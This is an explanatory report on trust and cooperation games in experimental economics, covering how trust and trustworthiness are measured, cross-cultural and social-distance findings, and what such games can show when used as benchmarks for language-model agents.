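# Trust and cooperation games as benchmarks for AI agents across cultures

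## What do trust and cooperation games measure, and how can they serve as a benchmark for an AI agent?

Trust and cooperation games are experiments in which people make choices about real money, and each person's earnings depend partly on what the others choose. Economists designed them to observe trust, generosity and cooperation in behaviour instead of asking about them in a questionnaire. In the best known, the trust game, one player sends money to a second player, who receives more than was sent and then decides how much to give back. Researchers now also have language models (programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of writing) play these games, and often compare the models' choices with people's.

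A benchmark is a standard test that lets researchers compare systems by their scores. Whether a game can serve as a benchmark for an AI agent depends on what the human scores mean. The games are popular, but the meaning of those scores is not fully settled. A recurring difficulty is that people tend to treat close partners differently from remote ones, and the difference may vary between populations.

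### The rules of the trust game

*Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995) introduced the trust game as the "investment game". *Trust Games and Beyond* (Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi, 2019) traces the name "trust game" to an earlier, simpler design by the economist David Kreps. In Kreps's version, the first player chooses whether to trust the second. If she does not, both get nothing. If she does, the second player chooses between $10 for each of them and a split that gives him $15 and costs her $5. Berg and colleagues let both players choose an amount, so researchers could measure trust as a quantity and compare averages.

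The game has two players, a sender and a responder, and it runs as follows:

1. The sender starts with an endowment E. The responder may also have an endowment, W.
2. The sender chooses an amount x, anywhere from nothing to all of E. The experimenter triples it, so the responder receives 3x.
3. The responder, who now knows x, chooses an amount y to return. Nobody multiplies this money, and the game ends.

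The sender earns E − x + y and the responder earns W + 3x − y, for a total of E + W + 2x. Increasing the amount sent, x, therefore increases the total, while the amount returned, y, only affects how the two players divide it.

Suppose both players start with $10. The sender passes $6, which becomes $18, and the responder returns $9. The sender ends with 10 − 6 + 9 = $13 and the responder with 10 + 18 − 9 = $19. Together they have $32, compared with $20 if the sender had kept everything.

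Two players who cared only about their own money would each leave with $10, although a full transfer would have given them $40 to share. Game theorists show this by backward induction, which means solving the last decision first. The responder loses a dollar for every dollar she returns, and no later round could reward her generosity, so she returns nothing, whatever x is. A sender who foresees this expects to end with E − x, so he sends nothing.

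The argument works only if nothing outside the game rewards a generous return. Berg and colleagues therefore had strangers play once, with no contracts and no means of punishment. They also used a double-blind procedure, so neither the other participants nor the experimenters could tell who had made which choice.

Contrary to the argument's prediction, 30 of the 32 senders passed something on, and five of them passed all $10, according to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, part of an online handbook of experimental economics. The average amount sent was $5.16. *Implications of Game Triads for Observations of Trust and Reciprocity* (Cox, 2000) gives the average return as $4.66, so senders as a group lost a little by trusting. But responders varied widely. Of the 28 whose partners had sent more than $1, EconPort counts 12 who returned a dollar or nothing and 12 who returned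 more than their partner had sent.

The result has held up reasonably well. The entry for *Trust, Reciprocity, and Social History* in FORRT's replication database records a successful re-examination by Ortmann and colleagues in 2000. Choi and Storr (2020), in *Market interactions, trust and reciprocity*, cite a later meta-analysis of 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants.

### Three ways to measure the same return

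Researchers usually read the amount sent as a measure of trust, and they largely agree on expressing it in money or as a share of E. Measures of trustworthiness vary more because researchers divide the money returned by different quantities, so the $9 from the example gives three quite different numbers.

| Measure | Formula | Value in the example | Value at which the sender breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
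| Return ratio | y / x | 1.5 | 1 |
| Share of the tripled transfer | y / 3x | 50% | 33% |
| Share of the responder's total wealth | y / (W + 3x) | 32% | 21% in the example |

The return ratio divided by three gives the share of the tripled transfer, which Choi and Storr describe as the convention in experimental economics. The share of total wealth is harder to work with because its break-even value changes with the amount sent. If the responder starts with $10 and the sender transfers $1, the responder has to return about 8% of her wealth for the sender to break even. If the sender transfers $10, the responder has to return 25%.

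Buchan, Croson and Dawes (2002), in *Swift Neighbors and Persistent Strangers*, use the share of total wealth, and their figures show how badly a reader can go wrong. In their standard version of the game, responders returned 35% on average. Anyone who takes this for a share of the tripled transfer will conclude that senders barely broke even. But the average sender had passed on 635 of 1,000 units, so an average responder held about 2,905, and 35% of that is roughly 1,017. That comes to about 1.6 times the amount sent, or 53% of the tripled transfer. (The conversion is approximate, because an average of shares is not the same as a share of averages. An exact one needs the individual choices.)

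The design of the game also affects the return ratio. In the original rules, as Cox describes them, the responder keeps her own $10 and can only return money out of the tripled transfer. Buchan and colleagues let her return her endowment as well. Other experiments give her no endowment. *Polymorphism of the Oxytocin Receptor Gene Modulates Behavioral and Attitudinal Trust*, a study of Japanese participants, gave 1,000 yen to the sender and nothing to the responder. If the sender transfers $6 out of $10, a responder who wants both players to finish with equal earnings returns $12 if she began with $10, but only $7 if she began with nothing. Her return ratio falls from 2 to about 1.2, even though her motive is the same.

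A trustworthiness score also depends on which transfers enter the average. Some experimenters use the strategy method, where the responder states in advance what she would return for every possible transfer. *Preferences of adolescents*, which describes experiments with Hungarian students, defines trustworthiness as the average share returned over all possible transfers, so a transfer nobody makes counts as much as a common one. Berg and colleagues observed responses only to amounts that senders actually sent. The strategy method is cheap and convenient to use with an AI agent, but the agent's score should be compared with human scores from the same method.

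### What the transfers express

A $6 transfer in a trust game can reflect motives other than trust. Cox defines a trusting action as one that creates a gain the players could share and exposes the sender to a loss if the responder keeps too much. But a sender may also send money because he cares about the responder or about total earnings, since each dollar he gives up gives the responder three.

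Cox's solution was to run the trust game alongside two versions of the dictator game. In a dictator game, one player decides how to divide money and the other has no decision to make, so the first player can't expect anything back. In one version, senders faced the usual choice with the usual tripling, but the responder could not return anything. In the other, the experimenter gave responders the same sums that responders in the trust game had received. These responders could pass money on, but they had no kindness to repay because no sender had chosen to give them the money.

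Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi report that senders in the published experiment gave an average of $5.97 in the trust game and $3.63 when no return was possible. Responders returned an average of $4.94 in the trust game and gave $2.06 when they had nothing to reciprocate. If these differences are taken at face value, senders would have given about 60% of the money without any prospect of a return. The trust game does measure trust, but the raw amount sent overstates it considerably.

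Sending money is also a gamble, and a sender may mind losing to a person more than losing to chance. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi describe an experiment by Bohnet and Zeckhauser in which participants demanded better odds to rely on a person than to accept a lottery with the same payoffs for them. This reluctance is called betrayal aversion. Fetchenhauer and Dunning found the reverse with a different procedure. When participants knew that 46% of responders were trustworthy, 54% of participants trusted, but only 29% took a lottery at the same odds. The two designs differ in several ways (in the second, a refusal to trust left the partner with nothing), so they do not settle how much betrayal aversion matters in general. They do show that a low amount sent is ambiguous, since it can reflect a poor opinion of the partner, a dislike of being cheated, or just a lack of generosity.

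Ashraf et al. (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, point out that returning money never earns the responder more when the game is played only once, so greed cannot explain a positive return. A sender, however, may be investing in the hope of a profit. A benchmark should therefore score the two roles separately rather than combine them into one measure of "prosocial" behaviour.

### Games of cooperation

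In the trust game one player moves first and the other reacts, while in the prisoner's dilemma both players choose at once. In one version of the dilemma, each player either takes 10 tokens or gives the other player 30. If both give, each ends with 30, and if both take, each ends with 10. If only one takes, that player ends with 40 and the other with nothing. Taking earns a player 10 tokens more whatever the other does, so self-interested players both take and end up worse off than if both had given.

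A player's choice to give depends on both their willingness to cooperate and what they expect their partner to do. Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2018) assume that some people will cooperate if their partner is likely enough to do the same. If that is right, two equally cooperative people can behave in opposite ways because they expect different things of their partners. The same is true of two groups of people, or of a person and a language model.

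The public goods game extends the problem to a group. Suppose four players have $10 each and can put any part of it into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among all four. Each dollar contributed becomes two, and the contributor gets back 50 cents. Each player therefore earns the most by contributing nothing, although each would leave with $20 if everyone contributed everything. In experiments, contributions typically fall between nothing and the full amount.

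### Social distance

All these games leave open who the partner is, which strongly affects how people play. Social distance is how close or remote a player perceives the other player to be. Because it is a perception, an experimenter can try to change it but cannot set it directly.

Some economists also use "social distance" to mean anonymity towards the experimenter. Choi and Storr cite a dictator game in which more than 60% of offers were zero under strict double-blind conditions, against a little over 40% when the experimenters could see who gave what. This difference is an effect of being watched, which a study can vary separately from the distance between the players.

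Experimenters have two main ways to vary the distance between players. One is to create minimal groups, which are based on an arbitrary label. Buchan and colleagues cite classic experiments in which psychologists sorted participants by whether they preferred the painter Klee or Kandinsky, or by whether they had overestimated or underestimated the number of dots on a page. In their own experiment, they gave each group instructions in a different colour. Afterwards they asked participants to rate how similar they felt to the others, on a scale from 1 to 7, to check whether the label had an effect. Minimal groups give experimenters control because members share no history and will not meet again as a group, so a difference in behaviour must come from the label or from what players infer from it.

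The alternative is to use natural groups, such as classmates or villagers, which exist before the experiment and continue after it. These are the groups people live in, but their effect on trust can reflect more than closeness. A sender may trust a fellow villager because he likes him, knows his record or expects the village to punish a cheat. Choi and Storr cite work by Habyarimana and colleagues in which favouritism towards the in-group seemed to come from norms that group members enforce rather than from a preference for similar people. If so, enforcement explains part of the natural-group effect, and a minimal group created with coloured sheets of paper cannot reproduce that part. Results from the two methods are therefore not interchangeable, and a study that finds no effect of a minimal group does not show that its participants treat friends and strangers alike.

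The comparison also has to exclude a partner's past conduct. *Trust learning in the repeated trust game*, a meta-analysis, distinguishes the general trust people show towards someone they know nothing about from the trust they base on evidence about that person. After a few rounds with the same partner, a sender is responding to what the partner has done, and the group label may no longer matter much.

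### Whose score it is, and what counts as a good one

When a trust-game score appears in a study of AI, it can describe three different things.

A language model may itself be the player. Researchers give it the rules and a role, and count its output as its action, which makes it a language model agent. The score then describes the agent's own choices. (It usually has no use for the money, so the payoffs are just numbers in its instructions unless the researchers attach some consequence to them.)

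Researchers may instead want the model to stand in for a human population. They might, for instance, use a persona prompt, which tells the model to answer as a person of a given nationality, age or background. They should then judge the model by how well it imitates that population. If those people return very little, a good imitation will also return very little, and this does not show that the model is untrustworthy.

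People can also play against an AI agent, in which case the people are the ones scored. *Trust Toward Robots and Artificial Intelligence* does this and treats the money participants are willing to give up as a measure of their trust in the opponent. The paper mentions a simplified format in which participants only decide how much to give to an opponent described by the experimenters. Cox's objection has some force here, because generosity can be mistaken for trust if the opponent cannot return anything.

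A number also needs a standard before anyone can call it good or bad. One standard is closeness to the results of a reference population. The other is a fixed requirement, for instance that a responder should always return at least what the sender gave up. EconPort's *Investment Game* justifies this requirement using a $10 transfer that is tripled to $30. If the responder returns between $10 and $30, neither player is worse off than at the start.

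The two standards conflict in the original data. Responders returned $4.66 for every $5.16 sent, a ratio of about 0.9. An agent that returned this proportion in every game would match the human average but fail the other standard every time. It would not be a very good imitation either, because most responders returned either next to nothing or more than they had been sent. Closeness to a population should therefore be measured against the whole spread of its behaviour.

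Only the reference standard makes sense for judging imitation. The fixed requirement looks better for an agent that handles money on somebody's behalf, since few people would want an assistant that cheats as often as students do. But it suits the responder's role much better than the sender's, because how much a sender should pass on depends on how trustworthy the partners are. An agent that sends everything to everyone is therefore not obviously preferable.

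"Human level" in a trust game means the level of particular humans, often students at one university, playing with a particular kind of partner. Test developers know this problem with reference populations from their work with people. Buros, an American organisation that reviews psychological and educational tests, asks how well the norm group represents the people for whom the test is intended, and it lists cultural background among the relevant dimensions.

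A benchmark needs what the theory of testing calls reliability and validity. Reliability is the degree to which a test gives consistent results when repeated under the same conditions. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a given interpretation of the scores for a given use. This definition of validity follows the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations issue jointly (NCME, *Testing Standards*). The textbook chapter *Reliability and Validity* (2018) illustrates validity with a test of extroversion that only measures how loudly people talk. The test may measure loudness very well, but an employer would be wrong to use it to choose telemarketers.

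Myers (2021), in *Test Validity*, notes that a test must be reliable before one can ask whether it is valid. But a benchmark needs more than reliability. An agent that returns exactly 1.5 times the amount sent in a thousand games with anonymous strangers has a very reliable score, but that score is no evidence of how it would treat a partner it considered close. Comparing the agent with people from several countries also requires measurement invariance, which means that the test relates to the trait it measures in the same way in every group. Invariance is in doubt if the same change of partner makes one population more trusting but does not affect another.

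## Does greater social distance lower trust in every population?

People usually send more money to a partner who feels close to them. Experimenters find this fairly often when the group already existed, as with classmates or fellow villagers. Their results are much less consistent when they create the group themselves, and in one such experiment Chinese students sent more to outsiders. When results differ between two populations, the populations may respond differently to social distance, or the manipulation may have made only one of them feel closer to the partner. Many of the experiments used small samples of students, which makes it hard to tell which explanation is right.

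### The effect of a group label

In their 2002 experiment, Buchan and colleagues varied the group while keeping the incentives fixed. They recruited 548 students, mostly of economics or business: 128 in Beijing and 140 each in Seoul, Osaka and Madison, Wisconsin. They chose stakes with similar purchasing power in each country, checked the instructions by having them translated back into English, and converted every endowment to 1,000 units.

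In each country they ran one session for each of three conditions:

- **Direct:** This is the ordinary trust game, in which the responder returns money to the person who sent it.
- **Group:** Two senders and two responders form a group of four and receive instructions in the same colour. Sender A sends money to responder B, and sender C sends money to responder D. Then B returns money to C, and D returns money to A.
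- **Strangers:** Sender A again sends money to B and receives a return from D, but there is no group. D's money came from a randomly chosen sender, and B's return goes to a randomly chosen sender.

| Condition | Mean amount sent (of 1,000) | Share of total wealth returned | Share of tripled transfer returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 635 | 35% | 56% |
| Group | 480 | 18% | 37% |
| Strangers | 387 | 14% | 33% |

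The 248-unit drop in trust may not be due to social distance alone, because the direct condition also has different incentives. In the direct condition, a sender can hope that the responder will reward her for a large transfer. In the other two conditions, her return comes from D, who does not know what she sent. If she sends all 1,000 units, B receives 3,000, but her own return is the same as if she had sent nothing.

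Only the group and strangers conditions share the same incentives, so only the difference between them isolates the effect of social distance. That difference was 93 units, a little over a third of the total fall. It was statistically significant for the amount sent but not for the share returned.

Even these 93 units do not measure trust alone. In either condition, a sender loses whatever she sends, however the others behave, so her transfer is close to a gift. The group label may have made students more generous towards fellow members, or more willing to contribute to a common effort, without changing how much they trusted anyone.

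### Cultural orientation and nationality

After the game, the students answered 17 questions about their values, such as whether people should live independently of others. Buchan and colleagues used the answers to calculate one score for individualism and one for collectivism, and classed each student by the higher score. They expected individualists to accept a temporary group easily. They reasoned that collectivists belong to a few lasting groups, such as family or school, and would not treat a group based on a coloured sheet of paper as one of them.

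The amounts sent fitted this prediction. Individualists sent about as much in the group condition as in the direct condition, and less to strangers. Collectivists sent more in the direct condition than in the other two, where they sent about the same amount. The interaction between condition and cultural orientation was significant (F = 4.12). The article gives P < .05 in the text and P < .01 in a table, and the first fits an F of this size. The interaction between condition and nationality was not significant (F = 1.33).

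Orientation did not correlate with nationality either. The four correlations were between −0.05 and 0.06, so classifying the Chinese students as collectivists and the Americans as individualists would have been little more accurate than guessing at random.

Nationality predicted how much students sent on average, independently of their orientation, so a country can be informative about the level of trust. But nationality did not reliably predict how students responded to a change of partner. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses country as a proxy for culture when comparing trust across social distances, because the comparison depends on that response.

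With only 56 senders in the direct condition and 112 in the strangers condition, or about 14 and 28 per country, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between countries. Each country also had only one session per condition, so a single unusual session could distort a result. The questionnaire was a crude measure too, since the two factors behind its scores explained only 12% of the variation in the answers. People may also judge their own independence by comparison with their compatriots, which would hide a difference between countries. The experiment therefore does not show that these countries have the same culture, but it does give researchers a good reason to measure their participants' orientation instead of inferring it from nationality.

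### One manipulation, two perceptions

Buchan and colleagues checked the label with a seven-point similarity scale. Ratings averaged 4.55 in the group condition and 3.95 in the strangers condition. This difference came from the individualists, because collectivists gave the same ratings in all three conditions.

The coloured instructions therefore seem to have changed social distance for some participants and not for others, so the experiment may not have tested how the collectivists respond to social distance. The same objection applies to any comparison between populations in which researchers change the partner's label and assume it means the same to everyone.

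However, the similarity ratings do not fully explain why the label affected transfers, because the label's effect did not shrink when the statistical model accounted for them. Buchan and colleagues suspect that one question about similarity was too narrow to measure a sense of shared identity. They also mention a rival explanation by Yamagishi, Jin and Kiyonari, who found that members of minimal groups favour each other because they expect generosity from the group in return. This would fit the group condition, where a sender's return comes from another member.

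### The conflict over China

The same difficulty underlies a disagreement about Chinese participants. Buchan, Johnson and Croson's *Let's get personal* (2006) compared students in the same four countries. According to its abstract, greater social distance had the expected negative effect in the United States but different effects elsewhere.

In its review of earlier work, *Does Trust Extend beyond the Village?*, by Etang, Fielding and Knowles, gives a more detailed account of the 2006 experiment. The researchers randomly assigned students to groups, whose members spent ten minutes introducing themselves. The students then played the trust game with someone from their own group or from another. American students sent and returned more within their own group, Chinese students sent and returned more to outsiders, and in Japan and South Korea the group made little difference.

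*Trust, Reciprocity, and Guanxi in China* (Song, Cadsby and Bi, 2011) calls the Chinese result perplexing. Many scholars have argued that trust in China depends heavily on guanxi, the personal ties that people form through shared experience and use to exchange favours. On that view, Chinese participants should favour insiders more than participants from most other populations do.

Song and colleagues tested this with groups that already existed. At the Dongbei University of Finance and Economics, as at many Chinese universities, classmates take almost all their courses together for four years and usually share dormitory rooms. Each student played twice, once with an anonymous classmate and once with an anonymous student from another class. Half played with the classmate first. Both players started each round with 20 yuan, and the researchers paid students their earnings from one of the two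 rounds.

The 58 senders gave classmates an average of 9.65 yuan and non-classmates 7.34 yuan (P = .02). Responders returned 1.65 times the amount sent when the sender was a classmate and 1.45 times when the sender was not, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = .66). With so few responders, however, the study could have missed a modest difference in trustworthiness.

Another 118 students, asked to decide hypothetically, said they would send an average of 11.36 yuan to a classmate and 8.05 yuan to a non-classmate. They did not expect a reliably better return from the classmate. The hypothetical and real decisions led to the same conclusion in this respect.

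### A measure that can create a difference

Social distance can also appear to affect trustworthiness because of how trustworthiness is measured. In a survey that Buchan and Croson published in 2004, students in China and the United States said they would return less as social distance increased. Song and colleagues suspect this happened because the survey expressed the return as a share of the responder's total wealth.

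Suppose a responder starts with 20 yuan, receives triple what the sender sends, and always returns 1.5 times the amount sent. If a classmate sends 10 yuan, she holds 50 and returns 15, or 30% of her wealth. If a non-classmate sends 7 yuan, she holds 41 and returns 10.50, or about 26%. She has treated the two alike, but she looks less trustworthy towards the non-classmate when trustworthiness is measured as the share of wealth returned.

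Song and colleagues also found an apparent effect of social distance in their own data when they used the share of wealth returned without accounting for the amount sent. The effect disappeared once they accounted for that amount. The choice of measure also matters in the 2002 experiment, where the share of wealth returned fell by about a fifth between the group and strangers conditions, but the share of the tripled transfer returned fell by only about a tenth.

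### Explanations for the Chinese results

Song and colleagues think the type of group explains the conflict, because ten minutes of introductions do not make an in-group for people whose groups form slowly. The similarity ratings from 2002 support this to some extent, as does the 2004 survey, which asked about real relationships. Etang and colleagues report that students in both countries in the survey would have sent nearly everything to a parent and just over 40% to a stranger from another country. So Chinese students do distinguish between close and remote partners when the relationships are real.

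If the manipulation created no closeness, it should have produced no difference in trust. That would explain the results from Japan and South Korea better than those from China, where students favoured the outsiders. The Chinese students may have felt they should be courteous to people they had not met, or the reversal may have been an accident of the sample. Favouring outsiders is not unique to China. Etang and colleagues cite an experiment by Netzer and Sutter in which Austrian students sent more to Japanese students than to other Austrians.

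The abstract of *Let's get personal* attributes the difference between countries to individuals' cultural orientation. This fits the general idea of the 2002 experiment but not its data, in which orientation did not vary with nationality and so could not explain why nationalities differed. If orientation did explain the difference in 2006, it must have varied with nationality among the second set of students, unlike the first.

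Natural groups raise a different problem, because trust can depend on a partner's record and the fear of punishment as well as on closeness. Song and colleagues reduced these influences by keeping participants anonymous. A sender knew that the partner was a classmate but not which one, and the partner could not find out who had sent the money.

In a second study, 60 students in Shanghai first rated how much they trusted an unspecified classmate and an unspecified non-classmate. They gave separate ratings for trust based on emotional ties and trust based on judgements of competence and reliability. A week later, they said what they would do in the trust game.

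Senders rated classmates higher on the first kind (4.92 against 3.97 out of 7), but not reliably higher on the second. Social distance explained 44% of the variation in transfers, but only 19% after the researchers controlled for the difference in feeling. They conclude that people send more to classmates because of an emotional bond, not because they expect a better return.

This is plausible, and it fits the finding that senders did not expect more back from classmates. But the evidence is limited because only 30 of the 60 students were senders, their decisions were hypothetical, and the researchers did not vary the feelings themselves. Sending money out of affection, without expecting a better return, may also be generosity rather than trust, and neither study included a dictator game that could separate the two.

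Finally, the experiments sampled different groups of Chinese participants. In 2002 they were business and economics students in Beijing. In the first study by Song and colleagues, most were studying business English or public administration at another university. These differences might explain part of the conflict between the results even if the type of group did not matter.

Temporary groups have a weak effect, which is still the best explanation for why some participants did not favour insiders. The reversal among Chinese students remains unexplained, and one experiment is weak evidence that people in China generally trust outsiders more. A larger experiment could help explain the reversal by putting the same Chinese participants in both kinds of group and asking how close they felt to each partner.

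### Trust between villages in Cameroon

In November 2008, Etang and colleagues tried to separate trust from generosity in experiments with 280 adults from two villages in rural Cameroon, about ten kilometres apart. All the participants belonged to the same ethnic group and spoke the same language, but 85% rarely visited the other village, and on average they had only 0.3 friends or relatives there.

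Villages are better natural groups for studying trust than clubs or churches, because people who already trust one another may choose to join the same club. These villagers had lived in their village for 34.5 years on average, and most had not chosen to live there.

Each sender received 800 CFA francs, about half a day's wage, and played with someone from one of the two villages. Senders passed on 74.1% of the money to partners from their own village and 63.2% to partners from the other, a statistically significant difference. The share returned did not differ reliably by the partner's village. No responder returned less than a third of the tripled transfer, so no sender lost money.

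The same senders also played a dictator game with a tripled gift, like the one Cox used. They gave 45.7% to fellow villagers and 41.4% to people from the other village. Once the researchers accounted for each person's gift in this game, the estimated effect of a shared village on the amount sent fell from 15.7% to 10.4%, so about a third of the effect came from greater kindness to fellow villagers rather than from trust. The senders also chose how much to invest in a gamble on a die, and this choice did not explain how much they sent.

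The procedure was less private than in the student experiments because many participants could not read and told the experimenter in person how much they wanted to send. This may have made everyone more generous, but it is harder to see why it would make the villages differ. The experiment is better evidence for an effect of social distance than most of the student studies, though it covers one small area and a fairly short distance. Even the less trusted partners received almost two thirds of the money.

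Belonging to the same group does not always raise trust. Etang and colleagues cite a study in Peru by Karlan, in which people trusted fellow church members more, but not fellow members of their credit group.

### Distance as a number

So far, social distance has meant a comparison between two kinds of partner. Psychologists have also tried to describe how generosity declines over a whole range of relationships, which they call social discounting. Strombach, Jin and colleagues (2013), in *Charity Begins at Home*, compared students in Bonn with students at Zhejiang University in China, using the formula

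v = V / (1 + kD)

Here D is the other person's social distance from the participant, and v is the amount the participant would give up so that this person receives a fixed reward. V is v at a distance of zero. The discount rate k determines how quickly generosity falls as distance grows.

Suppose V is €80 and k is 0.1. The participant would give up about €73 for someone at distance 1, €40 at distance 10 and €7 at distance 100. If k were 0.05, the amounts would be about €76, €53 and €13. The amount falls to half of V at a distance of 1/k, which is 10 in the first case and 20 in the second. It falls quickly with distance among close people and more slowly among remote ones.

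To estimate the curve, Strombach and colleagues asked each participant to imagine real people at seven social distances, from 1 (the closest person) to 100 (a stranger). At each distance, the participant chose repeatedly between keeping a larger sum and having both people receive €75. A participant who was indifferent between keeping €100 and the shared option was willing to give up €25. The researchers paid out 10% of the value of one randomly chosen decision and mailed the other person's share.

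Generosity declined with social distance in both samples, and neither V nor k differed reliably between them. The median k was 0.077 for the Chinese students and 0.069 for the Germans, so generosity halved at a distance of about 13 or 14. These two parameters alone would suggest that the groups behaved alike.

Comparing the groups at particular distances gives a different result. The Chinese students were less generous than the Germans at distance 1 but more generous at distances 20, 50 and 100. The researchers had expected the Chinese students to be less generous to remote people, because they assumed that collectivists draw a sharper line between insiders and outsiders. With seven comparisons, some differences could look significant by chance, and only the one at distance 100 (P < .001) would remain significant after a strict correction.

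The researchers also report that generosity dropped significantly between distances 1 and 2 in the German sample but not in the Chinese one. To capture this, they added a term to the formula that shifts the curve sideways, and the shift differed between the groups (P = .037). That difference disappeared when they included four participants they had left out, whose generosity hardly changed with distance.

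In this experiment, a number on the distance scale did not identify the same relationship in both populations, although both groups had the same instructions. Chinese students placed a family member at distance 1 in 81% of cases and at distance 2 in 64%, compared with 55% and 61% for German students. Strombach and colleagues argue, reasonably, that this difference cannot explain the steeper German decline, since the Germans named relatives about equally often at both distances.

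Strombach and colleagues measured generosity rather than trust, because the other person could not return anything. For trust research, the formula is useful mainly as a warning that comparing a friend with a stranger covers only two points on a curve. Two populations may match at those points and differ at other social distances.

### Partners from other countries

A partner's nationality conveys information about wealth and reputation as well as social distance. Ethnicity poses a similar problem, as shown by Fershtman and Gneezy's experiment with Jewish students in Israel, which Etang and colleagues describe. Both Ashkenazic students and students of Eastern origin sent more to Ashkenazic partners. If social distance had determined the transfers, each group would have sent more to its own members. The students were apparently responding to their beliefs about the two groups.

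In *Bounded Solidarity in Cross-National Encounters*, Bader and Keuschnigg (2020) tried to separate social distance from wealth. They recruited 1,674 people from 109 countries through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. In both a trust game and a dictator game, each participant made one decision with a partner from their own country, one with a partner from an unspecified country on a list of five poorer countries, and one with a partner from a similar list of rich countries. In this trust game, they doubled the transfer instead of tripling it.

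| Partner's country | Given in the dictator game | Sent in the trust game |
|---|---|---|
| Own country | 42.1% | 52.6% |
| Poorer country | 39.3% | 49.3% |
| Rich country | 37.9% | 50.2% |

Participants sent an average of 52.6% to compatriots and 49.8% to foreigners. The difference is highly statistically significant but small, which is unsurprising since participants knew nothing about their partner except a list of five countries.

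People gave more to partners from poorer countries in one game but trusted them slightly less in the other. The lower trust was misplaced, since responders from poorer countries returned more, 41.8% against 38.6%. A researcher who used only one of the games, with partners from poorer countries, could mistake an effect of wealth for an effect of social distance.

Transfers in both games also fell as cultural distance increased. Bader and Keuschnigg calculated this distance from published national scores on six dimensions, such as individualism and attitudes to hierarchy. They therefore used each participant's country as a proxy for that person's culture, which the 2002 experiment gives reason to question. The result shows that people trust less when their partner's country has a different cultural profile from their own country's, but not that they themselves fit their country's profile or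 that they see the partner as remote because of the difference.

Every partner in this experiment had a stated origin, so the difference of 2.8 percentage points could reflect extra trust in compatriots, reduced trust in foreigners, or both. Including partners of unknown origin would help separate these explanations. *Parochial trust and cooperation across 17 societies* (2017) describes a trust-game experiment that included partners of unknown group membership for comparison with insiders and outsiders.

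People also commonly favour compatriots in sharing games. In an experiment described by the University of Cologne, 6,182 people from 25 nations divided money between themselves and partners from each of these countries. Almost 90% shared more with compatriots than with foreigners. They also shared less with people from nations with which their own country had a past or present conflict, so they were again responding to more than how socially distant a partner was.

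These large numbers don't show that social distance lowers trust in every population. Bader and Keuschnigg estimated the effect for all their participants together, and they warn against drawing conclusions about single countries. Their sample shows why, with 228 people from the United States but only three from South Korea and one from Zambia. The average could be the same even if people in some of the 109 countries trusted foreigners as much as compatriots, or more.

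## Do people's scores show a stable disposition or a response to their surroundings?

People's scores in trust and cooperation games reflect both a stable disposition and their surroundings. Some people are more generous than others in game after game, but the rules of an experiment also affect how much people send and return, and the society they live in may too. These findings are compatible. Suppose four people send $2, $4, $6 and $8 in one version of the trust game and $1, $2, $3 and $4 in another. Their order stays the same, although the average falls by half. Studies of individuals mostly look at the order, while comparisons of procedures and countries look at averages, so strong evidence for one explanation does not count against the other.

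### The same people in different games

In *Humans Display a 'Cooperative Phenotype'* (2014), Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand had 576 people play a dictator game, both roles of the trust game and a public goods game. People who gave more in one game tended to give more in the others. The researchers concluded that people differ in a general and lasting inclination to give something up for someone else's benefit. Choices in punishment games correlated with one another but not with the cooperative choices, so willingness to pay to punish others seemed to be separate from this inclination. In *Humans display a reduced set of consistent behavioral phenotypes in dyadic games* (2016), Poncela-Casasnovas, Gutiérrez-Roig and colleagues likewise found that people playing different two-player games fell into a small number of consistent types.

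It is less clear how far this inclination carries over from one game to another. Peysakhovich and colleagues reported a strong correlation between giving in a dictator game and cooperating in a social dilemma, but Carlsson and colleagues did not find a strong one.

People's behavior in one role of the trust game is also only loosely related to their behavior in the other. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi describe an experiment by Chaudhuri and Gangadharan in which 100 people played both roles. Those who sent at least half of their money later returned 16% of what they received, and the others returned 18%, so the more trusting people were no more trustworthy. But those who returned at least a third had sent more than the others ($5.33 against $3.82). A correlation is the same in both directions, so the two results probably reflect one weak relationship and different ways of splitting the sample.

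### Traits that matter only in some situations

A disposition might affect behaviour only in situations where it is relevant. Someone who distrusts strangers has no reason to behave differently from someone who trusts them in a dictator game, because the other player makes no decisions. *The core tendencies underlying prosocial behavior* (Popov and Thielmann, 2024) tested this idea with a large online panel in Germany. Participants filled in questionnaires about 21 traits, such as altruism, vengefulness and self-control. Between three and ten weeks later, each played one game for real money.

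The researchers grouped the traits into four broad tendencies and predicted which games each would affect. Two of the games are new to this report. In the spite game, a proposer divides money, and the responder can cancel the proposer's share while keeping her own. In the volunteer's dilemma, no one in a group gets anything unless at least one member gives up some money.

| Tendency | Where it should matter | Variation in behaviour explained |
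|---|---|---|
| Concern for others, however they behave | Sender in the trust game | 1.7% |
| | Public goods game | 0.7% |
| Concern for others that depends on how they behave | Responder in the trust game | 0.4% |
| | Responder in the spite game | 0.8% |
| Self-regulation | Proposer in the spite game | 0.2% |
| | Volunteer's dilemma | 1.1% |
| Belief that others are well-meaning | Sender in the trust game | 1.5% |
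| | Public goods game | 1.8% |

Four of the eight predicted relationships were statistically significant: both for beliefs and one for each kind of concern. Under the theory, a tendency should also matter more in the games where a relationship is predicted than in the others, but there was little evidence for this. Only one of the comparisons between games was significant, and concern that depends on others' behaviour predicted the choices of senders and proposers, even though they had nothing to react to.

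This result supports the theory weakly but doesn't refute it. With about 400 people per game, the study was likely to detect a difference between two correlations only if it was at least about 0.17, and correlations between personality and behaviour in games rarely exceed 0.20. A single decision is also a noisy measure of a person's habits. The study does show that a personality questionnaire is a poor substitute for watching people play, but because each person played only one game, it could not show whether people behave consistently from one game to the next.

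### How much depends on the procedure

The average share of their money that senders pass on varies widely between experiments. *Cultures of Kindness* (Johnson and Mislin) collects 84 trust games from 65 papers, with 11,913 players in 29 countries. The average was 31% in one game and 76% in another.

Johnson and Mislin recorded nine features of each experiment, including the stakes, whether the responder had an endowment, and whether each participant played both roles. These features explained 44% of the variation between experiments in the average amount sent and 32% of the variation in the average share returned. These figures can't be compared with those of Popov and Thielmann, who tried to explain why individuals differ within one experiment. Averages are much less noisy than single decisions, so they are easier to explain.

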